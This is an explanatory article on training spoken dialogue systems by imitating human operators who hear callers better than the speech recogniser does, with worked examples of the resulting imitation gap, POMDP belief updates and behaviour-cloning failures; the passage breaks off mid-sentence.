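# Training dialogue systems on human operators who hear more than the machine does

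## How machines and human operators receive a caller's words

A spoken dialogue system is a computer program that holds a conversation by voice, usually to do one job, such as booking a flight, reading out a bank balance or finding out why the internet is down. Call centres have run such systems for decades, and phones and cars now have them too. At each point, the program has to decide whether to ask something, check something or act. Designers can write out those decisions by hand, or they can record people doing the same job and train the program to copy them.

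A dialogue system trained to copy recorded human operators usually receives less information than they did. An operator is anyone who conducts the system's side of a dialogue, whether or not the caller knows it is a person. Most operators in the recordings listened to the caller, but the program gets only the output of a speech recogniser, which turns audio into words and makes errors. For example, an operator who clearly heard "Boston" books Boston, while a program trained to copy that booking may have only "Austin" with a low score to go on. Information that the operator had and the learner lacks is called privileged information. The imitation gap is the difference between the operator's behaviour and the behaviour a learner acquires by copying it without that information.

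### One utterance, from sound to reply

*A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) gives the example of a caller who says "Book a flight to Austin". The recogniser converts the audio into an N-best list, which ranks its best guesses, here "Book a flight to Austin" followed by "Need a flight to Boston". Each guess has a confidence score, roughly the probability that it is right, which is 0.80 for the Austin sentence and 0.05 for the Boston one. The remaining 0.15 covers everything not on the list. A language-understanding component turns each guess into a dialogue act, a compact code for what the caller wants, such as flight(to=austin). The dialogue manager updates its record of the conversation and chooses a dialogue act in reply, perhaps confirm(flight(to=austin)). A generator puts that act into words ("So you want to fly to Austin, is that right?"), and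 a synthetic or pre-recorded voice speaks them.

The policy is the rule that picks the system's next act based on the information it has so far. The act in this example is a confirmation, in which the system checks an interpretation with the caller before relying on it. In commercial systems of the time, the policy was a flowchart. Williams estimated that a large one ran to about 100 pages and covered perhaps 1,000 situations.

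Recognition errors are more than a nuisance because confidence scores don't cleanly separate right guesses from wrong ones. On a question asking for a city and state in one of AT&T's deployed systems, the top guess was right 77.6% of the time. With its confidence threshold in place, the system accepted a correct guess in 60.3% of cases and a wrong one in 4.9%, so it rejected a correct guess for about one utterance in six.

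Those errors can disrupt a call. Williams reprints a conversation in which a travel system asks for the caller's full name, the recogniser returns "Athens in Akron", and the system asks whether the caller means Athens in Georgia or in Greece. This is a misunderstanding, in which the listener accepts a wrong interpretation as correct. Levin and Passonneau, in *A WOz Variant with Contrastive Conditions*, distinguish it from a non-understanding, in which the listener gets no interpretation at all or can't choose between several. A non-understanding is obvious at once, while a misunderstanding may not surface until many turns later, if at all.

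Many current voice agents have fewer parts. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, describe a cascade in which a recogniser writes a transcript and a large language model turns it into a structured action, such as a command to set a thermostat to 22 degrees. With correct transcripts, a small open model chose the right action for 82.3% of 594 requests. With transcripts from three recognisers that got 6 to 8% of the words wrong, accuracy fell to between 71.9 and 74.9%. In a matched test on 210 of the requests, changing one number lowered accuracy by about 22 percentage points and changing a negation lowered it by about 26, while changing a word like "the" lowered it by about 3.

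### How often the recogniser is wrong

The usual measure is word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "I was at home" and the transcript reads "He was at home" or "I was not at home", the rate is 25%. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) points out that either error could matter a good deal in a police investigation, but that the measure treats both the same as a dropped "at".

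In 2005 the best systems had word error rates of around 20 to 30%. In 2010 Williams gave the same range for the share of non-trivial questions on which the recogniser returned the wrong answer. A 2013 review of the field by Young, Gašić and colleagues, *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, still gave word error rates of 15 to 30% in cars and public spaces.

Headline error rates have fallen greatly since then. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) publicly compares 86 systems on 12 datasets. By late 2026 its leading systems had an error rate of around 4.4%. Harrington and colleagues give about 2% for the top system on read speech and 5 to 12% on spontaneous speech. Their own test used young men from Bradford and Leicester chatting in a quiet room with microphones round their necks. About 10% of the transcript was wrong, even though these conditions are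 close to the easiest for spontaneous speech.

Speech recognisers do much worse on telephone calls. Godambe, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible ASR*, tested them on real customer-support calls in Indian-accented English, recorded at the narrow bandwidth of a phone line. Off-the-shelf systems, including Google's telephony recogniser, got 27 to 30% of the words wrong. Training on calls from the same business reduced the error rate to 12.3%. Every system also did worse on customers, whose words a dialogue system needs to recognise, than on the company's own agents. The researchers attribute this mainly to background noise, since agents sit in offices and customers call from anywhere. On Gulf Arabic call-centre recordings, *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go Without Changing Its Weights?* (2026) reports error rates from 37.6 to 47.2% for three systems, though on a small sample.

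Noise can undo the progress made in speech recognition. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed audio to eleven current recognisers. The systems got between 0.8 and 2.5% of words wrong on a well-known passage read aloud in a studio. On audiobook sentences played in a room with other people talking and picked up by a distant microphone, they got between 38.7 and 94.9% wrong, mostly because they left words out. One system returned nothing within 30 seconds for 67 of 100 clips.

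A caller with an unusual accent on a bad line may still get roughly 2005-level speech recognition. In telecom and retail conversations, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found recognition errors mainly in names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, which the task depends on.

### The belief state

In *Using POMDPs for Dialog Management*, Young contrasts two designs for a program that must act on input like this. A conventional manager keeps a single best estimate of what the caller wants and needs special repair procedures when that estimate turns out wrong. The alternative keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to everything the caller might want, and updates it as new evidence comes in.

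For a caller whose goal stays the same during the call, and leaving out the dialogue history, the update is

b′(g) = η · Σ P(o | u) · P(u | g, a) · b(g)

where the sum runs over u, the things the caller may have said. Here b(g) is the old probability of goal g, and a is the system's last act. P(u | g, a) is the chance that a caller with that goal would say u in reply to it, and P(o | u) is the chance of the recogniser output o if the caller did say u. The constant η makes the new probabilities add up to one. Recognisers supply the reverse of P(o | u), namely how probable each guess is given the output. Williams shows that one can put the confidence scores in its place if no utterance is much more probable than another beforehand.

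Suppose a system serves 100 cities, all equally probable at the start, and asks for the destination. The caller names a city, and the recogniser returns only "Boston", with confidence 0.30. The system's belief in Boston is now 0.30, and the other 0.70 is spread over the remaining 99 cities, about 0.007 each. A conventional system that rejects anything below 0.40 would discard the answer and ask again. This system also asks again, but keeps its belief. The caller repeats the city, and the recogniser again returns "Boston" at 0.30.

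- Boston: 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09
- each other city: 0.00707 × 0.00707 ≈ 0.00005, or about 0.005 for all 99
- new belief in Boston: 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.005) ≈ 0.95

Together, two answers that a conventional system would have discarded make the city nearly certain. The right city doesn't even have to top the list. If the recogniser returns Austin at 0.50 and Boston at 0.30, and then Houston at 0.50 and Boston at 0.30, the same calculation gives Boston a probability of about 0.97. Young and colleagues count this among the method's main attractions, because a caller who persists will be understood as long as the right word keeps appearing somewhere on the list.

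The formula reaches 0.95 by treating the two recognitions as separate pieces of evidence, each depending only on what the caller just said. But the caller has the same accent and phone line both times, so the recogniser can make the same mistake twice. Suppose that a recogniser that has already misheard another city as "Boston" is half as likely to do so again as it is to recognise a real "Boston" a second time. The second answer then raises the belief only from 0.30 to 0.46. Such repeated errors do occur. In the telecom logs of *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, callers gave phone numbers in exactly the format requested, the system misrecognised them and prompted again, and more calls ended with a transfer to a human. Spelling out a name did not always help either.

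The system still needs a policy for choosing actions based on its belief state. The standard framework for finding one is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of states that the system can't see directly (in dialogue, the caller's goal, their latest words and the history so far), actions, noisy observations, probabilities that connect these, and a reward for each action in each state. The best policy takes the belief state as input and collects the most reward on average over the whole conversation. In a toy travel system that Williams describes, printing the right ticket earns 10 points, printing the wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 1. Issuing the Boston ticket at a belief of 0.30 is therefore worth 3 − 7 = −4 points on average, while at 0.95 it is worth about 9. In simulation, the POMDP policy beat one that tracked only a single hypothesis,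 and its lead grew as recognition got worse.

Real systems can't solve this exactly. Young and colleagues note that even a moderately sized system can have more than ten billion states, so designers give the policy a summary of the belief, typically 5 to 25 features such as the probability of the most probable goal and whether the caller has confirmed it.

### Two ways to learn from operators

Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning applied to decisions. An engineer collects examples that pair the situation at a turn with the operator's next action, then trains a model to predict the action from the situation. The trained model, or clone, serves as the policy. Suppose the top guess is Austin, with confidence between 0.4 and 0.5, and nothing has been confirmed yet. If operators confirmed in 70 of 100 such turns and went ahead in the other 30, a well-fitted clone confirms with probability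 0.7. The method needs no hand-written reward or simulated caller. Williams cites several groups that trained dialogue managers this way. He thought it might be attractive where one believes the recorded controller is optimal, giving the example of a person who sees the recogniser's output and runs the dialogue in real time.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reasons for an operator's actions. It assumes that the operator acted to maximise some reward, and searches for a reward that would make the recorded behaviour a good choice. A typical algorithm starts with a candidate reward, computes the best policy for it, compares that policy's behaviour with the recordings, and adjusts the reward until the two roughly match. For example, bank operators might always read account numbers back to the caller but never read back a question about opening hours. A large penalty for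 using the wrong account, a tiny one for giving the wrong branch's hours and a small one for every question the operator asks would explain both habits. The engineer can then give that reward to a planner, such as a POMDP solver, which computes a policy for whatever observations the machine will have.

### The Wizard-of-Oz method

Either method needs recordings, but a team that has not yet built its system has no conversations with it to record. Wizard-of-Oz studies solve this problem by having a person, the wizard, play all or part of the machine, usually in secret. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, 2024) recommends the technique particularly where trying out a design would otherwise take a lot of engineering. *Simulating speech systems* (Fraser and Gilbert, 1991) reviews its use for speech and suggests a general procedure.

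Recordings of people talking to each other are not enough for training a dialogue system, because callers talk differently to a machine. In *Effects of system voice quality on user utterances in speech dialogue systems*, Fraser and Gilbert (1991) analysed 100 flight enquiries to human agents, built scenarios from them, and collected 100 more dialogues with a simulated system. They told the new callers nothing about the service, and the callers concluded that they were talking to a computer. The two sets of dialogues differed significantly, and the simulated ones were generally easier for a computer to analyse.

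Some of that difference comes from what callers believe they are talking to. Gabriel Skantze's thesis chapter *Exploring non-understanding recovery* recounts a 1993 experiment by Amalberti and colleagues in which everyone spoke to the same travel agent through the same voice distortion. One group thought the agent was a computer, and the other thought it was a person on a noisy line. The groups spoke differently, mostly at the start, and many of the differences faded over later sessions. Skantze took this as a warning against designing around what callers currently expect of machines, which seems even better advice now that those expectations have changed so much.

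His more serious complaint about the method is that the wizard usually acts as a perfect recogniser. Experimenters tended to leave recognition errors for later, or hoped that better recognisers would eliminate them. Errors were also hard to simulate, because a wizard under time pressure can't invent realistic ones, and Fraser and Gilbert doubted that a wizard could read raw recogniser output fast enough to keep a conversation going.

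### What the operator perceived

In a standard Wizard-of-Oz study, as Levin and Passonneau describe it, the wizard replaces every component except the one that produces the replies. They proposed removing the wizard's advantages in steps, first by giving the wizard the recogniser's output instead of the caller's speech, then by also limiting the wizard to replies the system can give. For anyone training on the recordings, the most important difference is whether the wizard heard the caller or received only the recogniser's output, and this gives a simple way to sort the data.

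| Kind of data | Operator hears the caller | Operator gets recogniser output | Whom the caller expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human-human calls | yes | no | a person |
| Hearing wizards | yes | no | usually a machine |
| Restricted wizards | no | yes, real or simulated | a machine, or a person reading a screen |
| Mixed designs | yes | yes | either |

Human-human calls are by far the easiest to get in bulk. Godambe and colleagues had 100,000 hours of support calls for training their recogniser. But such calls are harder to interpret than they look. Skantze points out that an operator who shows no sign of trouble may still have missed words. With restricted wizards, an analyst can at least see exactly what information the operator received.

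Mixed data is the hardest kind to interpret. In an early design that comes close to it, described in *Dialogues for Telephone Services* (1991), the wizard heard everything the caller said and pressed keys, while software added recognition errors and delivered the replies. By contrast, when a call-centre agent listens to a caller while a live transcript scrolls past, the log pairs the recogniser's string with the agent's action. This log looks just like restricted-wizard data, although the agent may never have glanced at the transcript.

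A listener hears tone, hesitation, urgency, loudness and timing, which the string leaves out, according to *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice systems from the company Hume AI. Depending on how a caller says it, "I'm fine" can be reassurance, irritation or distress. A caller can say "yes" to a confirmation question so reluctantly that a sensible operator would stop and check. A listener can also tell a bad line from a television in the background or a second person in the room, and can get used to an accent after a sentence or two.

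Some speech recognisers have settings that deliberately delete fillers, repetitions and self-corrections. Mansoor and colleagues tested such settings and found that one system's error rate, measured against what the speaker meant to write, fell from 12.8% to 5.1%. These deletions suit a person dictating an email, but they remove hesitations such as "um" that an operator would want when deciding whether a caller is sure about a date.

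The string can also hide that speech was unintelligible, whereas a human operator would know to ask the caller to repeat it. Harrington and colleagues found 69 stretches of speech in their recordings that they could not make out, even after several rounds of listening. The recogniser wrote words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap.

The machine also has information that the listener lacks: a confidence score for each guess, scores for how well the sound matched each candidate word, and the runners-up. The runners-up are useful because, by Williams's estimate, when the top guess is wrong, the right answer is further down the list about half the time. A person who mishears "Boston" as "Austin" usually just hears "Austin" and has no list of alternatives to check. Showing a person the machine's information only partly helps. Skantze's operators, who could not hear the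 caller, saw each recognised word in a shade of grey, darker for higher confidence, because numbers would have been too slow to read. Williams doubted that an operator could make good use of a full distribution over dialogue states while keeping up a live conversation.

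## The imitation gap in dialogue data

Suppose an engineer trains a clone on millions of turns from ordinary calls, each pairing the recogniser's output with the action of an operator who heard the caller. The clone can learn at most how often operators took each action when the recogniser produced a given output. Those frequencies average the operators' actions over everything the caller might have said, and following them can be much worse than doing what a sensible person would do who saw only the recogniser's output.

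### What a clone converges to

Let u be what the caller said, o the recogniser's output and a the operator's action. The probability that the operator takes action a after hearing u is operator(a | u). It doesn't depend on o, because the operator never saw the recogniser's output.

Behaviour cloning usually minimises the average of −log clone(a | o) over the recorded pairs, which penalises the clone for giving a low probability to the action the operator took. Consider all the pairs with the same o. By a standard result called Gibbs' inequality, the penalty on them is smallest when the clone's probabilities match the frequencies of the actions. Each action came about in two steps: the caller said some u, which has probability P(u | o) given the output, and the operator responded to it. The clone therefore converges to

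clone(a | o) = Σ P(u | o) · operator(a | u)

where the sum runs over everything the caller may have said. In effect, the clone draws one of the possible utterances at random, weighted by probability, and then acts as the operator would after hearing it clearly.

This assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any policy. In a longer conversation, u stands for everything heard so far and o for everything recognised so far.

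In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved a general result they call policy averaging. When a learner observes only a part, f(s), of the full situation s, the best it can do is average the teacher's action probabilities over all the situations that look the same to it. The imitation gap is the difference between the teacher's policy and this average. In a phone call, s contains both the caller's words and the recogniser's output, and f keeps only the output.

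Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) derive the same average from the belief state in *To Distill or Decide?*. In their analysis, the ideal copy of an expert who sees everything averages the expert's policy over the learner's belief about the true situation.

Averaging does no harm if the operator would have done the same thing in every case. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) state in *RAIL* that an exact copy is possible if the teacher's observation adds no information about the teacher's action beyond what the learner's observation provides. A bank operator who reads every account number back to the caller meets this condition for the decision to read it back. But if two situations that both occur look identical to the learner and the teacher treats them differently, some mismatch remains no matter how good the model is.

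### Boston or Austin

Suppose each caller is equally likely to want a flight to Boston or Austin, and the recogniser identifies the right city 80% of the time. Booking the right city earns 10 points and booking the wrong one loses 20. Asking the caller to confirm the city loses 1 point, and the system always recognises the answer correctly. An operator who can hear the caller will book the right city immediately and earn 10 points on every call.

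When the recogniser returns "Boston", the caller said Boston in 80% of cases and Austin in the other 20%. The clone therefore books Boston with probability 0.8 and Austin with probability 0.2. How much it earns depends on how the system uses those probabilities:

- If it samples an action from them, it books the right city with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and earns 0.68 × 10 − 0.32 × 20 = 0.4 on average.
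- If it always takes the likeliest action, it's right 80% of the time and earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- A system that ignored the recordings and confirmed first would earn 10 − 1 = 9.

The sampling clone scores 9.6 points less than the operator. Only 1 point of that loss is unavoidable for a machine that can't hear the caller, since it could score 9 by asking. The clone loses the other 8.6 points by copying an operator who didn't need to ask.

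Confirming is worth it unless the machine is almost certain of the city. If it assigns probability b to the recognised city, booking at once earns 10b − 20(1 − b) on average, or 30b − 20. This exceeds the 9 earned by confirming first only when b is above 29/30, or about 0.967, so at 0.80 the machine should confirm.

The recordings contain no confirmations, so the clone gives that action a probability of zero. More recordings of the same kind don't change this and only make the clone's estimate of the wrong policy more accurate. Its estimate of how often operators booked Boston would typically be off by about 0.04 with 100 calls in which the recogniser returned "Boston", and by about 0.0004 with a million such calls.

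Even with the recogniser's confidence score added, both clones earn far less than the best policy. Suppose the score is 98% on 60% of calls and 53% on the rest, which still averages 80%. The best policy books at once on the first group and confirms on the second, for an average of about 9.2 points. The sampling clone improves from 0.4 to 3.3, because it now rarely books a city other than the recogniser's top choice when the score is high. The clone that takes the likeliest action still earns exactly 4. It books the top city whether the score is 98% or 53%, because the operators it learned from always booked without confirming, even when the score was low.

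### Actions that the teacher never needs

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a game called Poisoned Doors. In the version they tested, an agent chooses between four doors. The first gives 1 point but needs a ten-digit code, which is the same in every game and which the agent has to discover by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2 points each, and their positions change at random every game.

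The teacher knows which of the last three doors hides 2 points and opens that one. Over many games, it opens each of the three equally often, so a clone picks one of them at random. Since the other two doors lose 2 points each, the clone averages (2 − 2 − 2) ÷ 3, or about −0.67. An agent that doesn't know what is behind the doors should learn the code for the first door and take the 1 point there every time. But the teacher never touches the first door, so the recordings contain neither the code nor any sign that the door is worth opening.

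In Weihs and colleagues' experiments, pure imitation scored −0.59. Reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from rewards alone, scored 0 because it avoided the bad doors but didn't find the code, which is one of 59,049 possibilities. Combinations of the two scored −0.17. Their training method, ADVISOR, which relies on rewards instead of imitation wherever the learner can't reproduce the teacher's choice, scored 1.

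Confirmation in a dialogue corresponds to the first door, except that it's easy to find. A system that tried asking callers to confirm would quickly discover that it helps, but a clone trained only on recordings never tries it.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses an example closer to the airline call. One of two doors hides gold worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger that loses the agent 100. Listening at the doors deducts 1 point and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is. An expert who already knows where it is never listens, so a clone of that expert opens a door at random and averages −45 points. An agent that listens first gets 9, ignoring the discount on later rewards. The payoffs are the same as in the Boston-Austin example when the recogniser is no better than a coin flip and a wrong booking loses 100 points.

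In all these examples the learner starts from nothing, but many current voice agents are built on a language model that can already ask questions. Evidence from image models gives reason to doubt that such a model would keep asking after training on operators who didn't. *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined student models that had learned to match a teacher's answers to questions about pictures. The teacher received an enlarged crop of the relevant part, while the student received the whole picture, where that part typically took up about 1% of the visual input.

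Before this training, the base model used its zoom tool on every question. Afterwards, four published student models zoomed on 7 to 59% of questions, and they agreed with false claims about the picture 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the base model. They could still find the right spot when forced to zoom, so the training had reduced their use of the skill without removing it. If speech works the same way, training a voice agent on operators who hear more than it does could make it less likely than before to ask callers to repeat themselves.

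### When the gap does damage

Almost any machine trained to imitate an operator who hears more than it does will differ from the operator in some situations. That matters if the machine could have taken a better action. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives a sufficient condition for failure: behaviour that was optimal given what the expert could perceive is no longer optimal given what the imitator can perceive. Its example is a self-driving car that learns from drives in clear weather and then enters fog, where it should slow down although the clear-weather driver had no reason to. In the airline call, the condition holds whenever the machine's belief in the recognised city is below 0.967, because the machine should then confirm the city, while the operator books at once.

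One experiment tested the imitation gap in a maze of 13 by 13 cells. The expert always knew where the goal was, while the imitator could see it only from nearby. A clone of this expert never learned to explore, and did clearly worse than an agent trained on rewards with the same limited view. When the expert was also given the imitator's limited view, cloning quickly reached the best achievable score. Since only the expert's view changed, this is good evidence that the mismatch between the two views caused the failure.

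Grislain and colleagues' results on recordings of human drivers are harder to interpret. They compared plain cloning with cloning plus a penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. When the imitator could see only 4 metres around the car, the penalty reduced the share of time spent off the road from 2.15% to 0.77%. But it also reduced that share, from 2.54% to 2.13%, for an imitator that had everything the sensors recorded. They attribute this second reduction to things that drivers perceive but the sensors don't record, such as honking. It seems at least as likely that a penalty for leaving the road makes any imitator leave the road less.

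Even a small difference between what teacher and student can see may hurt the student's performance. Weihs and colleagues trained students to search a grid for a reward hidden in one corner. The students had a fixed field of view, and their teachers had the same view or a wider one. Students did nearly as well as possible when the views matched and far worse when the teacher could see even slightly further, although the widest mismatches didn't always produce the worst results.

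For the airline call, the damage depends on how often the recogniser is right and how large the penalty for an error is. Confirming first always earns 9 points. The table gives the average points for each kind of clone. In the last column, the penalty for a wrong booking is 100 instead of 20.

| Recogniser accuracy | Sampling clone | Likeliest-action clone | Likeliest-action clone, wrong booking costs 100 |
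|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | −5 | −45 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 4 | −12 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 7 | −1 |
| 95% | 7.2 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 98% | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.7 | 8.9 |

Booking immediately, as the operator did, is best when the chance of a recognition error is smaller than the cost of a confirmation divided by the difference in value between a right and a wrong booking. With the original costs, that threshold is 1/30, so the gap becomes harmless for the likeliest-action clone once the recogniser is right more than 96.7% of the time. For the sampling clone, the figure is about 98.3%. If a wrong booking costs 100, the threshold falls to 1/110, and even 99% accuracy isn't enough. The recogniser's error rate in Williams's AT&T data was far above both thresholds.

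Copying can also work with a mediocre recogniser when errors do little harm. Suppose a caller asks for a branch's opening hours. Giving the right hours earns 2 points, giving another branch's hours loses 1 because the caller has to ask again, and confirming still loses 1. At 80% accuracy, a clone that takes the most likely action earns an average of 1.4 points, while confirming first earns 1. The clone gives a different answer from the operator on a fifth of these calls, but no policy limited to the recogniser's top guess could score higher.

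Not every recognition error changes what the operator would have done. If the recogniser can't tell "a flight to Boston" from "fly to Boston", the machine can still be certain of the right action. Song and colleagues first bound the loss from copying in terms of decodability error, which is the average of one minus the probability of the most probable situation. For a single decision, the loss is at most twice this error times the range of possible rewards. In the Boston-Austin example, the decodability error is 0.2 and rewards span 30 points, so the bound is 12 points, compared with an actual loss of 9.6 for the sampling clone. They then show that the bound can use uncertainty about the expert's action instead of uncertainty about the situation. This can make it much tighter, because the expert often does the same thing in similar situations.

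### When later turns reveal what the operator heard

The example so far ends after one decision. Most calls go on longer, and what the caller says later often makes clear what the operator heard at the start.

Suppose the booking happens at the end of the call, after the caller has mentioned the city three times, and the recogniser's errors are independent. If the clone has all three outputs as input, its most likely action follows the majority, which is right 89.6% of the time and earns 6.9 points instead of 4. The gap keeps shrinking with more mentions, but more slowly if the recogniser tends to repeat its mistakes. A policy that books when all three outputs agree, which gives a belief of about 0.985, and confirms otherwise still does better, earning about 9.3 points.

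This works because the caller wants the same city throughout. Song and colleagues analyse a model in which each observation is misleading with some small probability δ. If the hidden situation develops in a predictable way, each new observation narrows it down further, and the total loss from copying stays roughly proportional to δ however long the episode lasts. If the situation keeps changing at random, earlier observations are little help in identifying the present one, and the mismatch with the expert can grow in proportion to δ times the number of steps. Consistent with this, learning from rewards overtook copying in their simulated walking robots when they added enough random noise to the motors.

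Calls contain both kinds of information. The destination is fixed, but a ten-character booking reference is ten separate facts, and hearing the seventh character doesn't help identify the third. If the recogniser gets each character right 98% of the time, it gets the whole reference right only 82% of the time. An operator who heard every character clearly might type the reference in without reading it back, and the clone would do the same even though it hears less clearly.

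Using the whole conversation as input also creates a problem, because the conversation includes the clone's own actions. In the recordings, an operator who said "Boston" had almost certainly heard the caller say it, so the operator's words were excellent evidence of what the caller wanted. When the clone says "Boston", it may be guessing, but it can't distinguish its own words from an operator's unless someone trains it to.

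Suppose hearing operators name the wrong city by a slip of the tongue on 1% of calls. Callers object to a wrong city, and the recogniser picks up 80% of their objections and reports a false one in 5% of other cases. The operator then goes with whatever the caller really said. Now the clone takes over. The recogniser returns "Boston", the clone offers flights to Boston, and the recogniser reports an objection. The two calculations compare how well Austin and Boston explain this sequence:

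- In the recordings, the relative weights are 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0016 for Austin and 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0396 for Boston. Austin has a probability of about 4%.
- For the deployed clone, which had no inside knowledge when it said "Boston", the factors 0.01 and 0.99 drop out. The weights are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for Austin and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for Boston, so Austin has a probability of 80%.

The clone learned the first calculation, so when the caller has just complained and probably wants Austin, it still continues with Boston 96% of the time.

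Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. They imagine a fast-food assistant that announces cheeseburgers, accepts a correction to tacos, and announces cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks. In their simplest example, a prize is in one of two boxes and an expert knows which. A model trained on recordings of the expert playing picks a box at random. Because the expert always picked the right box, the model then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is one half.

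Ortega and colleagues propose treating the system's own actions as choices that carry no evidence about what it couldn't see. The POMDP belief update already works this way, because it never uses the system's last act to infer what the caller wanted. They add that the problem largely disappears when the observations are rich enough to identify the hidden factor by themselves, as with a caller who speaks clearly on a good line.

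Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, measured how persistent the delusion can be. In one task, an expert who knows which of five options is right mostly picks it, and a clone of that expert gets noisy feedback on each of its own picks. In some settings, the clone chose an option at random on the first turn and was still repeating it after 2,000 turns of feedback, so it was right a fifth of the time. A small change in the noise could determine whether the clone failed this way or succeeded. In a simulated running task, giving the clone its recent history made it perform worse.

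Learners that practised in the environment during training avoided this problem and matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information. Swamy and colleagues prove that this holds more generally if the history eventually reveals what the expert knew and the learner can recover from its early mistakes. Shao's (2025) thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, also recommends policies that use the history to infer what the expert saw. It adds that hidden factors may influence both the recorded actions and their outcomes, so a learner can mistake correlation for cause. In Shao's example, airline prices and sales both rise during the holidays, and a naive learner concludes that higher prices sell more tickets.

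A clone that ignores its own past actions can have the opposite problem. Weihs and colleagues describe an agent in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. If the training data covers positions and past movements at random, past movements don't help predict the teacher's next step, and the clone steps left or right with equal probability until it can see an end. With ten cells on each side and a view of one cell, it takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 19 for walking to one end and turning back if necessary. On a phone call, such a clone might be unsure whether the caller said Boston or Austin, and ask what day they want to fly to Boston and then whether they'd like a window seat to Austin.

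### Covariate shift, clumsy operators and small datasets

A clone can also do worse than the operator for reasons that have nothing to do with hearing.

Covariate shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner's own actions lead to. Suppose a clone is trained on typed chats, where the operator and the machine read the same words. In one chat it fails to ask for a travel date and reaches the payment page without one. No operator was ever in that position, so the data contain no example of how to recover, and the clone may respond badly for the rest of the chat. In the classic analysis, which Shao's bounds include as a special case, an error rate of ε per turn can cause a loss that grows with ε times the square of the number of turns.

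The usual fix, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the learner act and has the teacher label the situations that result. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, measured the effect of such labels on a simulated robot arm that pushes objects aside to reach a target. The teacher knew where every object was, while the student's own arm often blocked its view. With 26,373 labels in each case, a student trained only on the teacher's runs succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes, and one whose labels included situations it had reached itself succeeded in 87.8%. The teacher had the same privileged information both times, so the 21-point difference is due to covariate shift. Their final system reached 90.7% and the teacher 96.7%, and the student's restricted view may account for some of the remaining gap.

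DAgger doesn't teach the clone to check whether the caller said Boston or Austin. If the engineer asks an operator who can hear the caller to label the clone's first turn, the operator answers "book Boston" or "book Austin" depending on what the caller said, so the labels still contain no confirmations. DAgger does help after a mistake, because the operator can show the clone how to respond once it has named the wrong city and the caller is annoyed.

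The gap and covariate shift can make each other worse, since a clone that can't reproduce the operator's choices ends up in unfamiliar situations more often. Song and colleagues varied the length of their robot tasks between 50 and 450 steps and found that the loss from behaviour cloning grew strongly with length. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, in which learner and expert saw the same things, had found little such growth. Song and colleagues conclude that errors may compound more fundamentally because the learner can't represent the expert's policy than because it has too little data.

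Operator error is a simpler problem than the imitation gap. If an operator hears "Boston on Friday" correctly but types Thursday, the system trained on that data learns to make the same mistake. Better operators fix this problem, but they don't close the imitation gap and may even widen it. An operator with worse hearing would have to confirm requests more often, which is the behavior the system needs to learn.

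Suppose operators confirm on 30% of the calls that the recogniser gets wrong and on 5% of the others, because the same noise affects both the operators and the recogniser. A clone that samples its actions then confirms 10% of the time and earns about 2 points instead of 0.4. A clone that always takes its most likely action still never confirms. Song and colleagues found something similar in noisy robot simulations, where the best expert to copy was one trained with more motor noise than the task had. The student could more easily predict that expert's actions from what it could see.

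With too little data, the clone's probabilities are unreliable. If the recordings contain two calls about Boise and both operators happened to put the caller on hold, the clone puts everyone who asks for Boise on hold. Dai and colleagues separate this problem from the gap by splitting the training loss into two parts. The fitting error measures how far the student is from the best possible average of the teacher's answers, and more data or a better model can reduce it. The observation residual measures how much the teacher's answers vary around that average, and it stays the same until the student gets more information. In the Boston-Austin example, the loss levels off at about 0.50 (using natural logarithms) however many calls the engineer adds.

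A loss that has levelled off doesn't prove that there is a gap, because operators who hear the same thing also act differently. To separate the two effects, an engineer can train a second clone on the same calls, with correct human-made transcripts added to its input. If both clones have enough data, any difference between their losses comes from information that the recogniser lost and the operator used. In the example, the second clone's loss falls to zero. On real calls, the comparison would underestimate the gap, because operators also respond to tone and hesitation, which a transcript leaves out.

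## Actions that were right for the operator and unjustified for the machine

An operator who hears a caller say "Boston" is right to book Boston at once. A machine that is only 80% sure of the city is wrong to do the same, even on the four calls in five where the caller does want Boston, because the operator and the machine should each act on the information they have.

An action is justified for an agent if no other available action has a higher expected reward under the agent's own belief state. For an action a, the expected reward is

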